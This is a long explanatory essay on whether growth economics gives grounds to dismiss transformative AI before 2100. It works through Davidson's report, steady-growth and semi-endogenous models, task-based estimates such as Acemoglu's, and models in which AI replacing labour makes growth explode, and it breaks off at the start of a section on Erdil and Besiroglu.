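# Do economic considerations rule out transformative AI this century?

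## The claim and the growth economics behind it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasters often define it as AI that raises the growth of gross world product, the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year, to roughly 20 to 30% a year, compared with about 3% now. In June 2021 the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, published Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a long report on whether economics gives good grounds for dismissing such AI before 2100. Davidson (2021) concluded that it does not.

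The report is mostly about explosive growth, meaning growth in gross world product above 30% a year. An economy doubles in 35 years at 2% annual growth, in a little over 23 years at 3%, and in about 2.6 years at 30%. Over 25 years, output roughly doubles at 3% growth and increases some 700-fold at 30%. Davidson's summary for lay readers, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), uses electrification to illustrate a tenfold speedup. Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950 to electrify their factories and homes, which would have taken seven years at ten times the pace.

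### How the argument runs

Davidson set out to check a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, who had put the chance of transformative AI at about 50% by 2050 and about 80% by 2100. Those are high probabilities for an extraordinary claim, and economic forecasting looked like the obvious place to find a reason to lower them. If economists had strong reason to expect growth of about 3% a year until 2100, they would also have strong reason to doubt that transformative AI, which by definition brings growth of 20 or 30% a year, will arrive this century. That inference is valid, so the argument depends on whether economists have strong reason to expect 3% growth.

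Davidson thinks economic considerations do not rule out transformative AI this century. Income per head in the richest countries has grown steadily at about 2% a year for 150 years, and extending that trend to 2100 implies a century without transformative AI. But most of the models economists use for such projections take the pace of technological progress as given and set it near its recent average. Such models cannot produce explosive growth whatever happens in AI, so their forecasts are poor evidence about what AI would do. Davidson points instead to the much longer record, in which growth has risen a great deal, and to ordinary growth models, many of which produce explosive growth once the modeller assumes that machines can do people's work. He argues that ruling out explosive growth requires rejecting every theory that makes it plausible, and that nobody understands growth well enough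 to do that with confidence.

This is an argument about what economists are entitled to dismiss. It would succeed even if explosive growth were fairly improbable.

### The probabilities

Davidson's report puts the probability of explosive growth this century above 10%. This figure comes from multiplying two estimates, a probability above 30% that sufficiently advanced AI is developed in time and a probability above one third that explosive growth occurs if that AI exists.

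His own best guess, in an appendix, is about 30%. He first estimates a roughly 45% chance that a "virtual worker", meaning AI that can do any task a first-rate human could do remotely, is developed by 2080, which would leave two decades for growth to rise. This is a weighted average of Cotra's method (which he reads as giving about 50%, weighted at 70%), a survey of AI researchers (45%, weighted at 15%) and his own earlier study of historical analogies (15%, weighted at 15%). Given a virtual worker, he estimates an 80% chance that this kind of AI tends to cause explosive growth and a 75% chance that no unforeseen bottleneck prevents it, for a combined 60%. Multiplying 45% by 60% gives 27%, and a small allowance for explosive growth from some other cause brings the total to about 28%, which rounds to 30%. The lay summary gives about 25%.

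These figures are imprecise, and Davidson says that on another day he might have written 15% or 60%. The 75% comes from bottlenecks, on which he had done very little research. Only the 60% is based on economics. The 45% relies heavily on Cotra's method, so the final figure cannot independently support her forecast.

The most likely of his four outcomes in the same appendix, at about 40%, is a slowdown in which income per head grows by less than 1.5% a year and growth never surges. He assigns about 25% to growth near its recent pace and about 8% to a lasting rise to between 5 and 30% a year. He finds both extremes plausible for related reasons, which the research equation below makes clear.

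### Three questions that are easily confused

A person can believe that someone could build transformative AI but doubt that it would make growth explode, or believe that it would but doubt that this will happen soon.

Growth theory offers almost no help in judging whether anyone can build transformative AI. That depends on algorithms, hardware and money, and Davidson treats it as outside his focus and takes his figures from elsewhere. Anton Korinek reviewed a draft of Davidson's report in *Comments on GWP Growth* and agreed that the existing growth process cannot be used to predict the arrival of AI that replaces labour. He wrote that such a prediction would require evidence that labour had become steadily easier to replace over the past two centuries, and that he knew of no clear sign of this in the data.

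Whether growth would explode if the AI existed is a question for growth theory. When the AI will arrive is an engineering question, but growth models bear on how long growth would then take to climb. In some of the models Davidson studied, growth takes a few decades to reach 30% even with robots that can do every job, though he himself expected it to take years. He also accepted that the economic data then available made an explosion before about 2040 less likely, but thought they hardly changed the odds for 2050 to 2100. A good case against explosive growth in the next decade or two can therefore leave open the possibility of it later in the century.

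*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the economic literature, defines AI as transformative once it makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. Trammell and Korinek expect a radical acceleration to follow under almost any standard assumptions, but this is a result of their models, and the definition itself sets no growth rate.

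Korinek describes how very capable AI might arrive while measured growth stays low. In his example, an island of humans trades with an island of AIs, selling oil and buying marvellous services. Technology on the AI island doubles every year, but its services make up a small part of what the humans consume, and the AIs' demand for energy raises the price of the oil the humans also use. Output rises modestly by the humans' measure, while the AI economy nearly doubles each year. Something similar could happen in one country's accounts, because gross domestic product counts goods that people consume or invest in, and much of the energy and upkeep an AI system uses would count as an intermediate cost. Korinek called this one of his central scenarios.

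By the growth definition, the AI on that second island is not transformative. Even a well-founded forecast of 3% growth to 2100 would rule out AI that multiplies measured output, but not AI that can do everything a person can.

### Output, capital and ideas

Growth models start from a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. A common one is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers and other durable equipment) and L is labour. A is total factor productivity, the output per combined unit of capital and labour, which economists use to measure technology. The exponent α measures how strongly output depends on capital and is often set to a third.

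A toy economy with 8 machines, 8 workers and A equal to 1 makes 8 units of output a year. If A doubles, the same machines and workers make 16. If only the number of machines doubles, output rises to about 10, and reaching 16 by adding machines alone takes 64 machines in total. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital. In Davidson's example, a billion good new laptops given to the workers who need them most would raise world output noticeably, but after ten billion, the next billion would do very little because there would be nobody to use them.

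Diminishing returns eventually stop growth that comes from investment alone. Suppose the toy economy puts a fifth of its output into new machines, each of which takes one unit of output to build, and a twentieth of its machines wear out every year. At the start it builds 1.6 machines a year and loses 0.4, so it grows. At 64 machines it makes 16 units of output, builds 3.2 machines and loses 3.2, so it stops growing unless the number of workers or the level of technology rises.

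A machine can be in only one factory at a time, but every factory can use the same design for a better solar panel at once. Economists call ideas non-rival because one firm's use of an idea takes nothing from another's, and Paul Romer put this property at the centre of growth theory in 1990. So if the toy economy doubles to 16 machines and 16 workers, output doubles to 16 without any new ideas, because the second set of factories copies the first. Economists call this constant returns to scale. If technology (A) doubles too, output rises to 32, so doubling all three inputs has quadrupled output. Returns to scale are increasing whenever doubling all the inputs more than doubles output.

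### Which inputs can output produce?

Increasing returns make growth accelerate only if the inputs are accumulable, meaning that they grow when output grows. Machines are accumulable because part of output goes into building them. Labour was too when more food meant more people, but since about 1880 people in the richer countries have had fewer children as they became wealthier.

Korinek reduces the matter to whether the returns to all the accumulable inputs together are decreasing, constant or increasing. An example shows why this determines the shape of growth. Suppose the stock of accumulable inputs is 100 and investment adds 3 a year, so the stock grows at 3%. Now suppose the stock doubles to 200.

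- If output rises by only half, investment rises to 4.5 and the growth rate falls to 2.25%. Something from outside has to keep growth going.
- If output doubles, investment rises to 6 and the rate stays at 3%, which is exponential growth.
- If output rises two and a half times, investment rises to 7.5 and the rate goes up to 3.75%. With every further doubling it goes up again, and growth is super-exponential.

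If AI could do what workers do, investment could increase the supply of labour as it now increases the supply of machines, and the returns to accumulable inputs would rise.

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how far machines can stand in for workers. In the table, the economy always starts with 8 machines, 8 workers and 8 units of output. The number of machines then changes, while the number of workers and the technology stay fixed.

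| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output with 64 machines | Output with 8,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.3 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 16 | 80 |
| 2 | 20.7 | 1,005 |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 26.7 | 2,672 |

When σ is below 1, adding machines cannot raise output above a ceiling, here 12 units, because each input is essential and the scarce one limits output. When σ is above 1, enough machines can replace any worker, though each replacement may take more capital than the last. In an example from Davidson, one unit of capital replaces the first worker, two replace the second and three replace the third. With perfect substitutes, each worker takes the same amount of capital to replace. According to Trammell and Korinek, the elasticity between capital and labour today is no higher than 1, and the central question is whether and when AI will raise it. Above 1, machines can sustain growth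 by themselves if enough output goes into building them. For the growth rate to keep rising, technology usually has to improve as well.

### Where technology comes from

The formula does not explain why A rises. In an exogenous growth model, the modeller sets A's growth rate from outside the model, typically as a constant percentage a year, and in the long run that rate alone determines how fast income per head grows. With α at a third, growth of 1% a year in A leads to growth of 1.5% a year in income per head, because the stock of machines grows along with output. Most of the projections to 2100 that Davidson examined work this way, so he gives their agreement on 1 to 3% growth per head little weight as evidence about AI. These models are reasonable tools if this century resembles the last one, and the dispute is over whether it will.

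A semi-endogenous growth model explains technology by research, and assumes that ideas get harder to find. In its steady state

growth of A = λ × (growth in the number of researchers) ÷ (1 − φ)

The research-returns parameter φ describes how the existing stock of ideas affects the discovery of new ones. If φ is below 1, steady progress needs ever more researchers, and if it is below 0, past discoveries make new ones harder to find. The other parameter, λ, accounts for researchers getting in one another's way, and equals 1 if they never do. With λ at 1 and φ at −1, a research workforce that grows by 4% a year produces technological progress of 2% a year. If the workforce grows by only 1% a year, progress slows to 0.5%, and if it stops growing, the rate of progress falls towards zero.

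This is the main reason Davidson gives a 40% probability to a slowdown. The United Nations projects much slower population growth over the century, and the share of people who do research cannot rise forever. The same equation also underlies his case for explosive growth, because if AI systems could do research, investment could expand the research workforce without waiting for births. He put about 75% on population growth being the ultimate explanation of the past century's steady rise in income, which is partly why he took both stagnation and explosion seriously.

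### Three views of the century

On the steady-growth view, income per head in the leading countries will keep rising at about 2% a year, or more slowly as the research workforce stops expanding. On the explosive-growth view, AI that can replace workers throughout the economy will let investment increase the supply of labour, and growth will accelerate far beyond anything on record. On the weak-links view, AI will raise growth only slowly, because essential tasks that machines cannot do, or cannot do much faster, will limit overall growth. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, a review of the finished report, the economist Benjamin Jones argued that such bottlenecks make growth of 30% "very unlikely", though he declined to give a probability.

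## The case that growth will stay near its present rate

The best evidence for the steady-growth view is that the great inventions of the past 150 years did little to change the growth rate. Income per head in the United States, which economists usually take as the technological frontier, has risen by about 2% a year on average since 1870, enough to multiply it nearly twentyfold. Electrification, the internal combustion engine, aircraft, antibiotics, semiconductors, personal computers and the internet all arrived during that period. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones (2026) compares AI with these earlier inventions. As the blog Conversable Economist quotes him, none of them appears to have changed the long-run growth rate, although many automated some of the work of research as well as production.

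The case for explosive growth relies on AI speeding up research. Better instruments and computers have sped up research for decades, yet growth has stayed where it was. Anyone who expects AI to raise growth tenfold has to explain why it would do so when electricity and computing did not.

In a talk with the same title as his essay, Charles Jones describes a "business as usual" scenario in which growth would have slowed without the great inventions, each of which arrived in time to keep it at 2%. AI would be the latest of these, and could change working life as much as electricity did while only keeping growth at that rate for a few more decades. Jones calls this view pessimistic but possible, and in the essay he calls an acceleration "distinctly possible".

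Recent figures show no sign of a speedup. US output per hour worked grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and has grown by 1.6% a year since, according to *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) from ITIF, a technology policy institute. ITIF favours a long-wave explanation, in which a broadly useful technology becomes cheap and good enough to spread, brings 20 to 30 years of strong growth, and then runs out of new uses. If AI starts another such wave, growth might return to its post-war pace, far below 20 or 30% a year.

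### What the standard projections assume

Most of the projections of world output to 2100 that Davidson examined add less theoretical support to this record than they appear to. They use exogenous growth models, in which the modeller effectively chooses the long-run growth of income per head by choosing the pace of technological progress. Future population also comes from an outside source, often the United Nations, and the model itself calculates only how much capital people accumulate.

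If capital's exponent α is one third, assuming that technology grows 1.33% a year yields 2% annual growth in income per head, and assuming 10% yields 15%. Modellers choose a rate near 1.33% because technology has grown at about that rate since 1900. Davidson concluded that the projections give no more support to steady growth than the raw data do.

The 150-year trend is still evidence. Davidson himself gave it more weight than the longer historical record when forecasting the near future, because the data are more recent and better. But whether the trend will last to 2100 depends on what caused it and whether that cause will continue.

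### The knife-edge problem

Economists have struggled for decades to find a theory in which steady exponential growth arises naturally. In most models meant to explain technology, growth stays constant only if some parameter has one exact value, which economists call a knife-edge condition.

A simple model of research shows the difficulty:

new technology each year = δ × (number of researchers) × A^φ

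Here A is the level of technology, δ is a constant, and φ is the research-returns parameter. Suppose the number of researchers never changes and technology starts growing at 2% a year. If φ is exactly 1, doubling A doubles the yearly addition to A, so the growth rate stays at 2% forever. The table shows what happens if φ differs slightly from 1.

| Value of φ | Growth at the start | After 150 years | After 450 years |
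|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1.1 | 2% | 2.9% | 20% |

At 0.9, growth keeps falling towards zero, while at 1.1 it keeps rising until the equation gives infinite output after 500 years. That only means the model must break down before then.

Nothing obvious would hold φ at exactly 1. Researchers may find the easy ideas first, which lowers φ, while existing knowledge helps them find new ideas, which raises it. Davidson saw no reason for the two effects to balance so precisely. He raised the same doubt about Robert Lucas's 1988 model, in which growing skills drive economic growth. Growth in that model is steady only if a person who knows twice as much learns exactly twice as fast, and Davidson asked why the factor should not be 1.9 or 2.1.

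Setting φ to 1 also conflicts with the historical record. The number of researchers has grown enormously, which in the equation above should have made technology grow faster and faster. Instead, growth in income per head stayed roughly constant. Some later models avoid this conflict by spreading researchers over a growing number of product lines, but they add another knife-edge condition: the number of product lines has to rise exactly in proportion to the population.

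Jakub Growiec, one of Davidson's reviewers, proved in 2007 that a wide class of growth models needs some knife-edge condition to produce steady growth. Steady growth is still possible, since some mechanism could keep that condition satisfied. Davidson's example of such a mechanism comes from a 2000 model by Oded Galor and David Weil. In the model, faster growth leads parents to have fewer children and educate them more, and the smaller population then slows research. Slower growth has the opposite effect, so the growth rate tends to return to a steady level.

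### Peretto's way out

Pietro Peretto proposed a different self-correcting mechanism in *Robust Endogenous Growth*, a 2020 paper that Davidson treats as one of the two serious attempts to solve the problem. In his model, research has increasing returns, which would normally make growth accelerate. But higher returns also attract new firms, and as the number of firms grows, each gets a smaller share of total research spending. Ordinary market incentives lead new firms to enter at exactly the rate that keeps growth constant, without any parameter having to take a special value.

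Davidson doubted the model for two reasons. In the model, the number of firms grows faster than the population, so markets should be fragmenting, but many real markets have become more concentrated. The model also implies that if a government banned new firms, output would become infinite in finite time. Letting people start companies freely would then be an enormous market failure, because each new firm would dilute research that could otherwise have made everyone vastly richer.

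He still moved slightly towards expecting steady growth, because some other balancing pressure might exist even if Peretto has the details wrong. That seems fair, since a trend that has continued through two world wars and a depression does seem to be stabilised by something. But nobody has convincingly identified a force that would keep growth at 2% whatever happens to the population.

### Why the best theory predicts a slowdown

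Semi-endogenous models, the other serious attempt to explain steady growth, attribute it to growth in the number of researchers. They allow φ to take any value below 1, and φ can drift over time without growth falling to zero or rising to infinity. The exact condition they need is exponential growth in the research workforce. The workforce did grow roughly exponentially in the twentieth century, since births tend to rise in proportion to population.

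Charles Jones (2025) writes economic growth as research productivity multiplied by research effort. On his account, productivity has been falling, so steady growth has required constantly increasing effort. He calls this the Red Queen theory, after the Lewis Carroll character who must run to stay in the same place.

Suppose φ is −2.1, meaning that ideas get harder to find quite quickly, and λ is 1, meaning that researchers never get in one another's way. The steady rate of productivity growth is then the growth rate of research effort divided by 3.1, so if effort grows more slowly, the steady rate falls in proportion.

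- If research effort grows by 4% a year, productivity grows by about 1.3% a year. With α at a third, income per head grows by about 1.9%, close to the historical record.
- If research effort grows by only 0.5% a year, productivity grows by about 0.16% and income per head by about 0.24%.

The economy would reach the lower rate gradually. If growth in research effort dropped overnight from 4% to 0.5%, the same equation implies that productivity would grow by about 0.7% a year after 25 years and 0.5% after 50. Most of the slowdown would still come well before 2100.

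Davidson cites a 2017 projection by Peter Kruse-Andersen in which income per head grows by an average of 0.45% a year to 2100. That projection does not even allow for slower population growth.

Population growth already fell during the twentieth century while income growth held up, which is an obvious objection to semi-endogenous theory. Its proponents answer that other changes made up the difference. John Fernald and Charles Jones estimated in 2014 that the rising share of people doing research accounted for 58% of US growth since 1950, and better education for another 20%. Women and Black Americans also gained access to jobs that had been closed to them, which put more talent to use. None of these changes can continue indefinitely. Davidson thought that steady income growth despite slower population growth was only weak evidence against the theory.

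The theory that best explains past growth of 2% predicts that growth will fall well below that rate, and Davidson found no convincing theory in which 2% growth continues without some special condition. The expectation that it will continue therefore rests mainly on the trend. Anyone who relies on theory to dismiss explosive growth should expect growth to slow rather than stay at 2%.

### What AI adds in the task-based estimates

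Economists who expect steady growth can also account for AI directly, by adding up how much money it would save. The best-known estimate of this kind is in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, by Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. He released the paper as a draft in April 2024 and published it in a journal the next year (Acemoglu, 2025).

He applies Hulten's theorem, which implies that if a task accounts for 1% of the economy and AI makes it 10% cheaper, productivity in the whole economy rises by about 0.1%. The total effect therefore depends on the share of tasks that AI will change and the average saving on each.

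The economist Tom Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, sets out the inputs to the 2024 draft. Acemoglu took from earlier research that AI could affect 20% of US tasks, and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of all tasks. He put the average saving in labour costs at 27%. Multiplying again gives 1.24%, but labour is only part of what a task costs, and the final result was a rise in total factor productivity of at most 0.71% over the whole decade, or about 0.07% a year. (The figures imply that labour makes up about 57% of costs.)

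Acemoglu thought even this estimate might be too high, because the early evidence of savings came from tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He expected smaller savings on tasks where a good decision depends heavily on context, and allowing for this lowered the estimate to 0.53%. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts the later forecast at a GDP gain of 1.1 to 1.6% over ten years, with productivity rising by roughly 0.05% a year. GDP rises more than productivity because firms also invest in more equipment.

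Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in June 2024 and got a median of 0.68 percentage points of extra productivity growth every year. Acemoglu's 0.71% is for a whole decade, so their estimate is about ten times as large. They read the evidence on each input more optimistically, and because the formula multiplies its inputs, modest disagreements compound. Doubling the share of tasks AI can affect, the share worth automating and the saving on each would raise Acemoglu's result eightfold. Aghion and Bunel also compared AI with earlier technologies. An AI boom like the American digital boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s would add 0.8 points a year, and one like Europe's electrification in the 1920s would add 1.3.

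Later estimates mostly fall between Acemoglu's and theirs. In Cunningham's list, the OECD expected AI to add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US productivity growth, a paper for the European Central Bank estimated about 0.3 points a year for the euro area, and IMF researchers estimated about 1% in total over five years for Europe. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected that AI would make the US economy 1.5% larger by 2035 and 3.7% larger by 2075, a gain equal to less than two years of ordinary growth.

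These forecasts share assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The IMF researchers used Acemoglu's framework and nearly the same values for his three inputs. Penn Wharton also assumed that firms would profitably automate 23% of the tasks open to AI. If that figure is far too low, several of the forecasts are wrong.

### Cunningham's objection

In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, Cunningham (2025) criticized most academic forecasts for assuming no growth in what AI can do. He said that Acemoglu's forecast and Aghion and Bunel's both effectively project the abilities of existing systems forward.

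This is largely right about the inputs. Acemoglu's 20% comes from a 2023 study of which tasks language models could affect, and his savings estimates come from early experiments with AI tools. His 23% is a forecast for the next decade, but only of the share of those same tasks that firms will find worthwhile to automate. Penn Wharton allows for some improvement by assuming that the saving per task grows from about 25% to 40% over several decades, but its estimate of the share of tasks open to automation still starts from a judgement about generative AI as it stood at the time.

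A forecast built this way can be a good estimate of the effects of firms adopting a given generation of AI. It offers little guidance on the effects of a system that can do nearly all tasks, because the formula assumes that AI changes only a small fraction of them. Much of the disagreement between forecasters comes from how large a fraction they assume. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) found published estimates of AI's addition to annual growth over the next decade ranging from 0.1% to 30%.

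### How far the case reaches

There is a strong case that growth will stay near its present rate for the next decade or so. Growth has stayed near 2% through every earlier wave of automation, and productivity has recently been weak. AI that helps with a limited set of tasks might add almost nothing to growth, and at most would raise it to the rate of a good decade.

The case that growth will stay near its present rate for the rest of the century depends on people remaining the scarce input. In the standard projections, labour supply follows a population forecast regardless of output. In the semi-endogenous models, growth slows because research needs people and the number of people stops rising. The task-based estimates are small because they assume people will keep doing about 95% of the work in much the same way. These assumptions are reasonable for a world without transformative AI, but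 they cannot be used to show that transformative AI will not arrive, because AI that replaced workers and researchers would make all of them false.

The slowdown forecast is the clearest example. If AI systems did the research and their numbers grew fast enough to increase research effort by 20% a year, steady productivity growth would rise to about 6.5% a year, even with φ still at −2.1.

A defender of the steady-growth view can reply that human labor has remained scarce through 150 years of automation, and that AI may leave people enough essential work to keep it scarce. This is a serious argument, but it depends on what AI will be able to do, which the growth record alone cannot settle.

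## The case that AI replacing labour would make growth explode

Economists who take explosive growth seriously mostly use the same models as economists who expect 2% growth. They change one assumption, that all labour comes from people. Davidson illustrates this with a deliberately extreme story in which Google announces tomorrow that it has built robots that can do any task a human worker can, at lower cost. The labour force would then include both people and robots, and anyone who wanted more labour could pay to build more robots.

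If AI could replace workers, higher output would again increase the supply of labour, as it did before about 1880, when higher output still led to larger populations. More output would pay for more AI workers, who would produce more output and, if some did research, more ideas. Davidson expects, by default, that growth would then accelerate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, also find explosive growth plausible if AI can replace labour broadly, though they warn against high confidence.

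### From AI workers to Y = AK

In the toy economy of 8 machines and 8 workers, increasing the machines to 64 only doubled output because the number of workers stayed at 8. If firms could also build workers, they could have 64 of each, and output would rise eightfold.

To turn this into a growth rate, suppose that an AI worker can do everything a person can, and that building one takes a fixed amount of output. Firms divide their investment between machines and AI workers in whatever proportion produces the most. With capital's exponent α at a third, they put a third of the money into machines and two thirds into AI workers, and they have no reason to change that split as the economy grows. Doubling the total therefore doubles both, and output doubles too. The human workforce stays the same size, so its contribution soon becomes too small to matter. Output is then simply proportional to capital:

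Y = A × K

K now includes AI workers as well as machines, all valued at what they cost to build. A is the annual output of one unit of this capital.

Each year the economy invests a share s of its output, which adds s × A × K to the stock of capital. It also loses a share δ of the stock to wear and tear. Dividing the net change by K gives

growth rate = s × A − δ

Suppose an economy has 100 units of capital. Each unit yields 0.4 units of output a year, a fifth of output is invested, and 5% of the capital wears out each year. The economy makes 40 units, invests 8 and loses 5, so it grows by 3%. To grow by 30%, it would have to invest 35 units. If it still invests a fifth of its output, it needs to make 175 units a year, or 1.75 per unit of capital.

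A yield of 0.4 is roughly what the United States gets now, with output of about $29 trillion in 2024 and a capital stock that Erdil and Besiroglu put at $70 trillion. An economy could therefore replace every worker with AI and still grow at only about 3%, if the AI were expensive enough to leave that yield unchanged. Full automation removes the shortage of workers that limits growth today, but how fast the economy then grows depends on how much the AI costs.

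### What AI workers would have to cost

In the 2025 revision of their survey, Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. When A is 0.4, a machine takes two and a half years to produce output worth its own cost, and when A is 1.75, it takes about seven months. Explosive growth requires AI systems and robots that can produce output worth their own cost in well under a year, while most of that output goes to uses other than making copies.

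The toy economy shows how cheap that is. One worker with one machine makes one unit of output a year, and a machine costs one unit. The table assumes that firms invest a fifth of output, that AI workers and machines both wear out at 5% a year, and that firms split their investment between the two in the best proportion.

| Cost of an AI worker | Yearly output per unit of capital | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
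| 18 months of a human worker's output | 0.40 | 3% |
| 12 months | 0.53 | 6% |
| 6 months | 0.84 | 12% |
| 3 months | 1.33 | 22% |
| 2 months | 1.75 | 30% |

The faster capital wears out, the higher the yield needed for a given growth rate. Computer chips lose their value much sooner than buildings do, and if 30% of all capital wore out each year, growth of 30% would need a yield of 3 instead of 1.75. The required yield falls if more output is invested. Some East Asian countries have saved about 40% of their output, and at that rate, with 5% wear, a yield of 0.875 would be enough for 30% growth.

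Automation could also change investment. Better machines raise the return on saving, and Trammell and Korinek show that under standard assumptions about people's preferences, saving cannot fall fast enough to stop the acceleration. Their survey also includes a model by Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff in which automation shrinks the economy. In that model, the young save out of their wages, while the old own the robots and spend everything they have. Better robots lower wages, so the young save less and the next generation has less capital. The assumption about who saves looks doubtful, because people who live mainly on wages currently save a smaller share of their income than people who live on capital. If automation moves income from workers to owners of capital, investment should rise.

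The robots also have to be able to build robots. Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray worked out the condition in a model that Trammell and Korinek summarise. If making robots always takes human labour, the number of people limits the number of robots, and robots raise the maximum level of output without removing the limit. Growth continues without limit only if, given plenty of other capital, one unit of robot labour can produce more than one unit of robot labour. Mookherjee and Ray named this the von Neumann singularity condition, after John von Neumann's work on self-replicating machines.

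Suppose machines can reproduce without human help, but making consumer goods still takes both machines and human workers. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is exactly 1 and capital's exponent is a third, then growth of 30% a year in the stock of machines would make consumption grow by about 10% a year. Trammell and Korinek treat this as a special case, since with a lower elasticity human labour would hold consumption back.

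Firms could eventually adopt AI even if it never became cheaper. If a machine that can do all work costs a fixed amount of output and wages keep rising, the machine must eventually become worth buying. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth will probably come at some point, whether or not current data show any sign of it. This argument is weak for the present century, because if such a machine cost ten times too much to compete with people, wages growing at 2% a year would take about 116 years to close the gap.

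In 2001 the economist Robin Hanson modelled a switch from human to machine labour, assuming that the price of computing hardware halves every two years. At first robots cost too much to compete with people, so firms use all their capital as ordinary equipment and output grows by 4.3% a year. Once robots become cheap enough, growth jumps to 45% a year. Most of that growth comes from the rapid fall in hardware prices, which contributes little while human labour is still the scarce input.

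### Why growth would keep rising

If the level of technology, A, is fixed, the economy grows quickly but at a constant rate. Any improvement in technology raises A and therefore the growth rate. Steady technological improvement produces steady growth in today's economy, but after full automation it makes growth accelerate.

Suppose again that the economy starts with a yield of 0.4 and grows by 3% a year. If technology improves by 1.33% a year, close to its average since 1900, the yield takes about 110 years to reach 1.75, the level at which growth reaches 30%. If technology improves by 5% a year, it takes about 30 years, and at 10% about 15. Growth is certain to accelerate in this model, but it would not reach 30% this century if AI started out expensive and technology kept improving at its historical rate.

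AI researchers could speed up technological progress. Their number would grow with output, like the rest of the AI workforce, so progress would no longer depend on the number of human researchers. Ideas might still get harder to find, though. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues used about 80 years of US data to estimate φ, the parameter for returns to research, at −2.1.

Even so, the returns to accumulable inputs are increasing. If φ is −2.1 and adding researchers doesn't make the others less productive, permanently doubling the research workforce eventually makes technology about 25% more advanced. Doubling the machines and AI workers alone doubles output, and the better technology raises it to about two and a half times its original level, so each doubling of capital eventually makes the next one faster.

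### Do these models prove too much?

Some of these models predict infinite output at a definite date, which is impossible. Critics argue that we therefore shouldn't trust the same models when they predict 30% growth.

Davidson replies that every model applies only within a range. Physical limits would stop growth long before output became infinite, but the equations could still be roughly right until growth reached those limits. In the fully automated economy with φ at −2.1, if the share of output invested stays constant and nothing wears out, output on the long-run path becomes infinite 17 years after growth reaches 30%. About six years into those 17, output has already grown tenfold and growth is near 47% a year, so someone could reject everything the equations imply after that date and still expect explosive growth.

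Davidson also points out that many models produce explosive growth without output becoming infinite. If technology improves at a constant rate in an economy where Y = AK, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite on every date. If technology reaches a physical ceiling, growth levels off at s × A − δ, where s is the share of output invested, A is at its maximum and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. With a maximum A of 2, a fifth of output invested and 5% wear a year, the economy would grow by 35% a year.

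A fixed supply of land or other natural resources also keeps growth from becoming infinite. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which resources earn 5% of income and automation raises capital's share from 33% to 95%. If technology improves at 1.33% a year, steady growth rises about 13-fold, from 2% to about 27% a year. Getting there could take a very long time, though. If each unit of capital initially produced 0.4 units of output a year, the economy invested a fifth of its output, and 5% of capital wore out each year, growth would take about 150 years to reach even 20%.

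None of these paths can continue forever either, since a century of 30% annual growth would multiply output about 250 billion times. But the claim is only that annual growth could exceed 30% at some point before 2100. The infinite-output objection is a good reason not to use these models to describe an economy near its physical limits, but it gives little reason to dismiss a decade or two of very rapid growth.

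### How much automation the models require

The conditions for explosive growth differ from model to model. In models that treat capital and labour as two broad inputs, capital accumulation can sustain growth if the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1. In a model of this kind used by the economist William Nordhaus, the growth rate rises without limit if capital also keeps becoming more productive. According to Davidson, semi-endogenous models also predict explosive growth at realistic parameter values once the elasticity is above 1.

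An elasticity above 1 does not guarantee fast growth, because the machines may still be too unproductive. At an elasticity of 2, the toy economy with 8,000 machines and 8 workers makes 1,005 units of output. Investing a fifth of that output adds 201 machines, but 400 wear out, so the stock shrinks. For long-run growth of 30%, each machine would have to become about 16 times as productive.

At an elasticity of exactly 1, growth can accelerate if capital becomes important enough in production. If AI did all the research and φ were −2.1, capital's exponent would have to rise above about 0.68, roughly twice its present value. At that value of φ, automating research alone would not make growth accelerate.

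Task-based models set a stricter condition. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones described an economy in which output requires many different tasks, none of which can fully make up for another. If machines take over a fixed set of tasks, growth rises only temporarily. If they take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth is steady, as may have happened over the past two centuries. Growth keeps accelerating only if machines take over all the tasks, or if they take over a growing fraction of the remaining tasks each year while technology also makes capital more productive.

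An elasticity below 1 between tasks is compatible with perfect substitution between people and machines. Cooking and delivering a meal may both be essential, but if a robot can do either job as well as a person, the restaurant can replace its whole staff. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh found that people and machines can be perfect substitutes even when machines can't do every task. Trammell and Korinek explain that if the range of tasks machines can do expands faster than the stock of machines, firms still use people for some of those tasks, so an extra machine can do the same work as an extra person.

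Davidson concluded from several such models that explosive growth would require AI that greatly speeds up automation across a very wide range of tasks in production, research and the adoption of new technologies. A system that wrote all the world's software but changed little else would not be enough.

In most of these models, workers' share of income falls towards zero, but wages could rise or fall. If machines are only imperfect substitutes for people, a huge supply of them makes human work more valuable. If they are perfect substitutes and land is scarce, wages can fall even as output rises sharply.

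### Erdil and Besiroglu's three drivers

Erdil and Besiroglu base the case on increasing returns, rapid growth of the AI workforce, and a one-off gain from automating many tasks at once. The three overlap, but each could produce explosive growth under assumptions that the others don't need.

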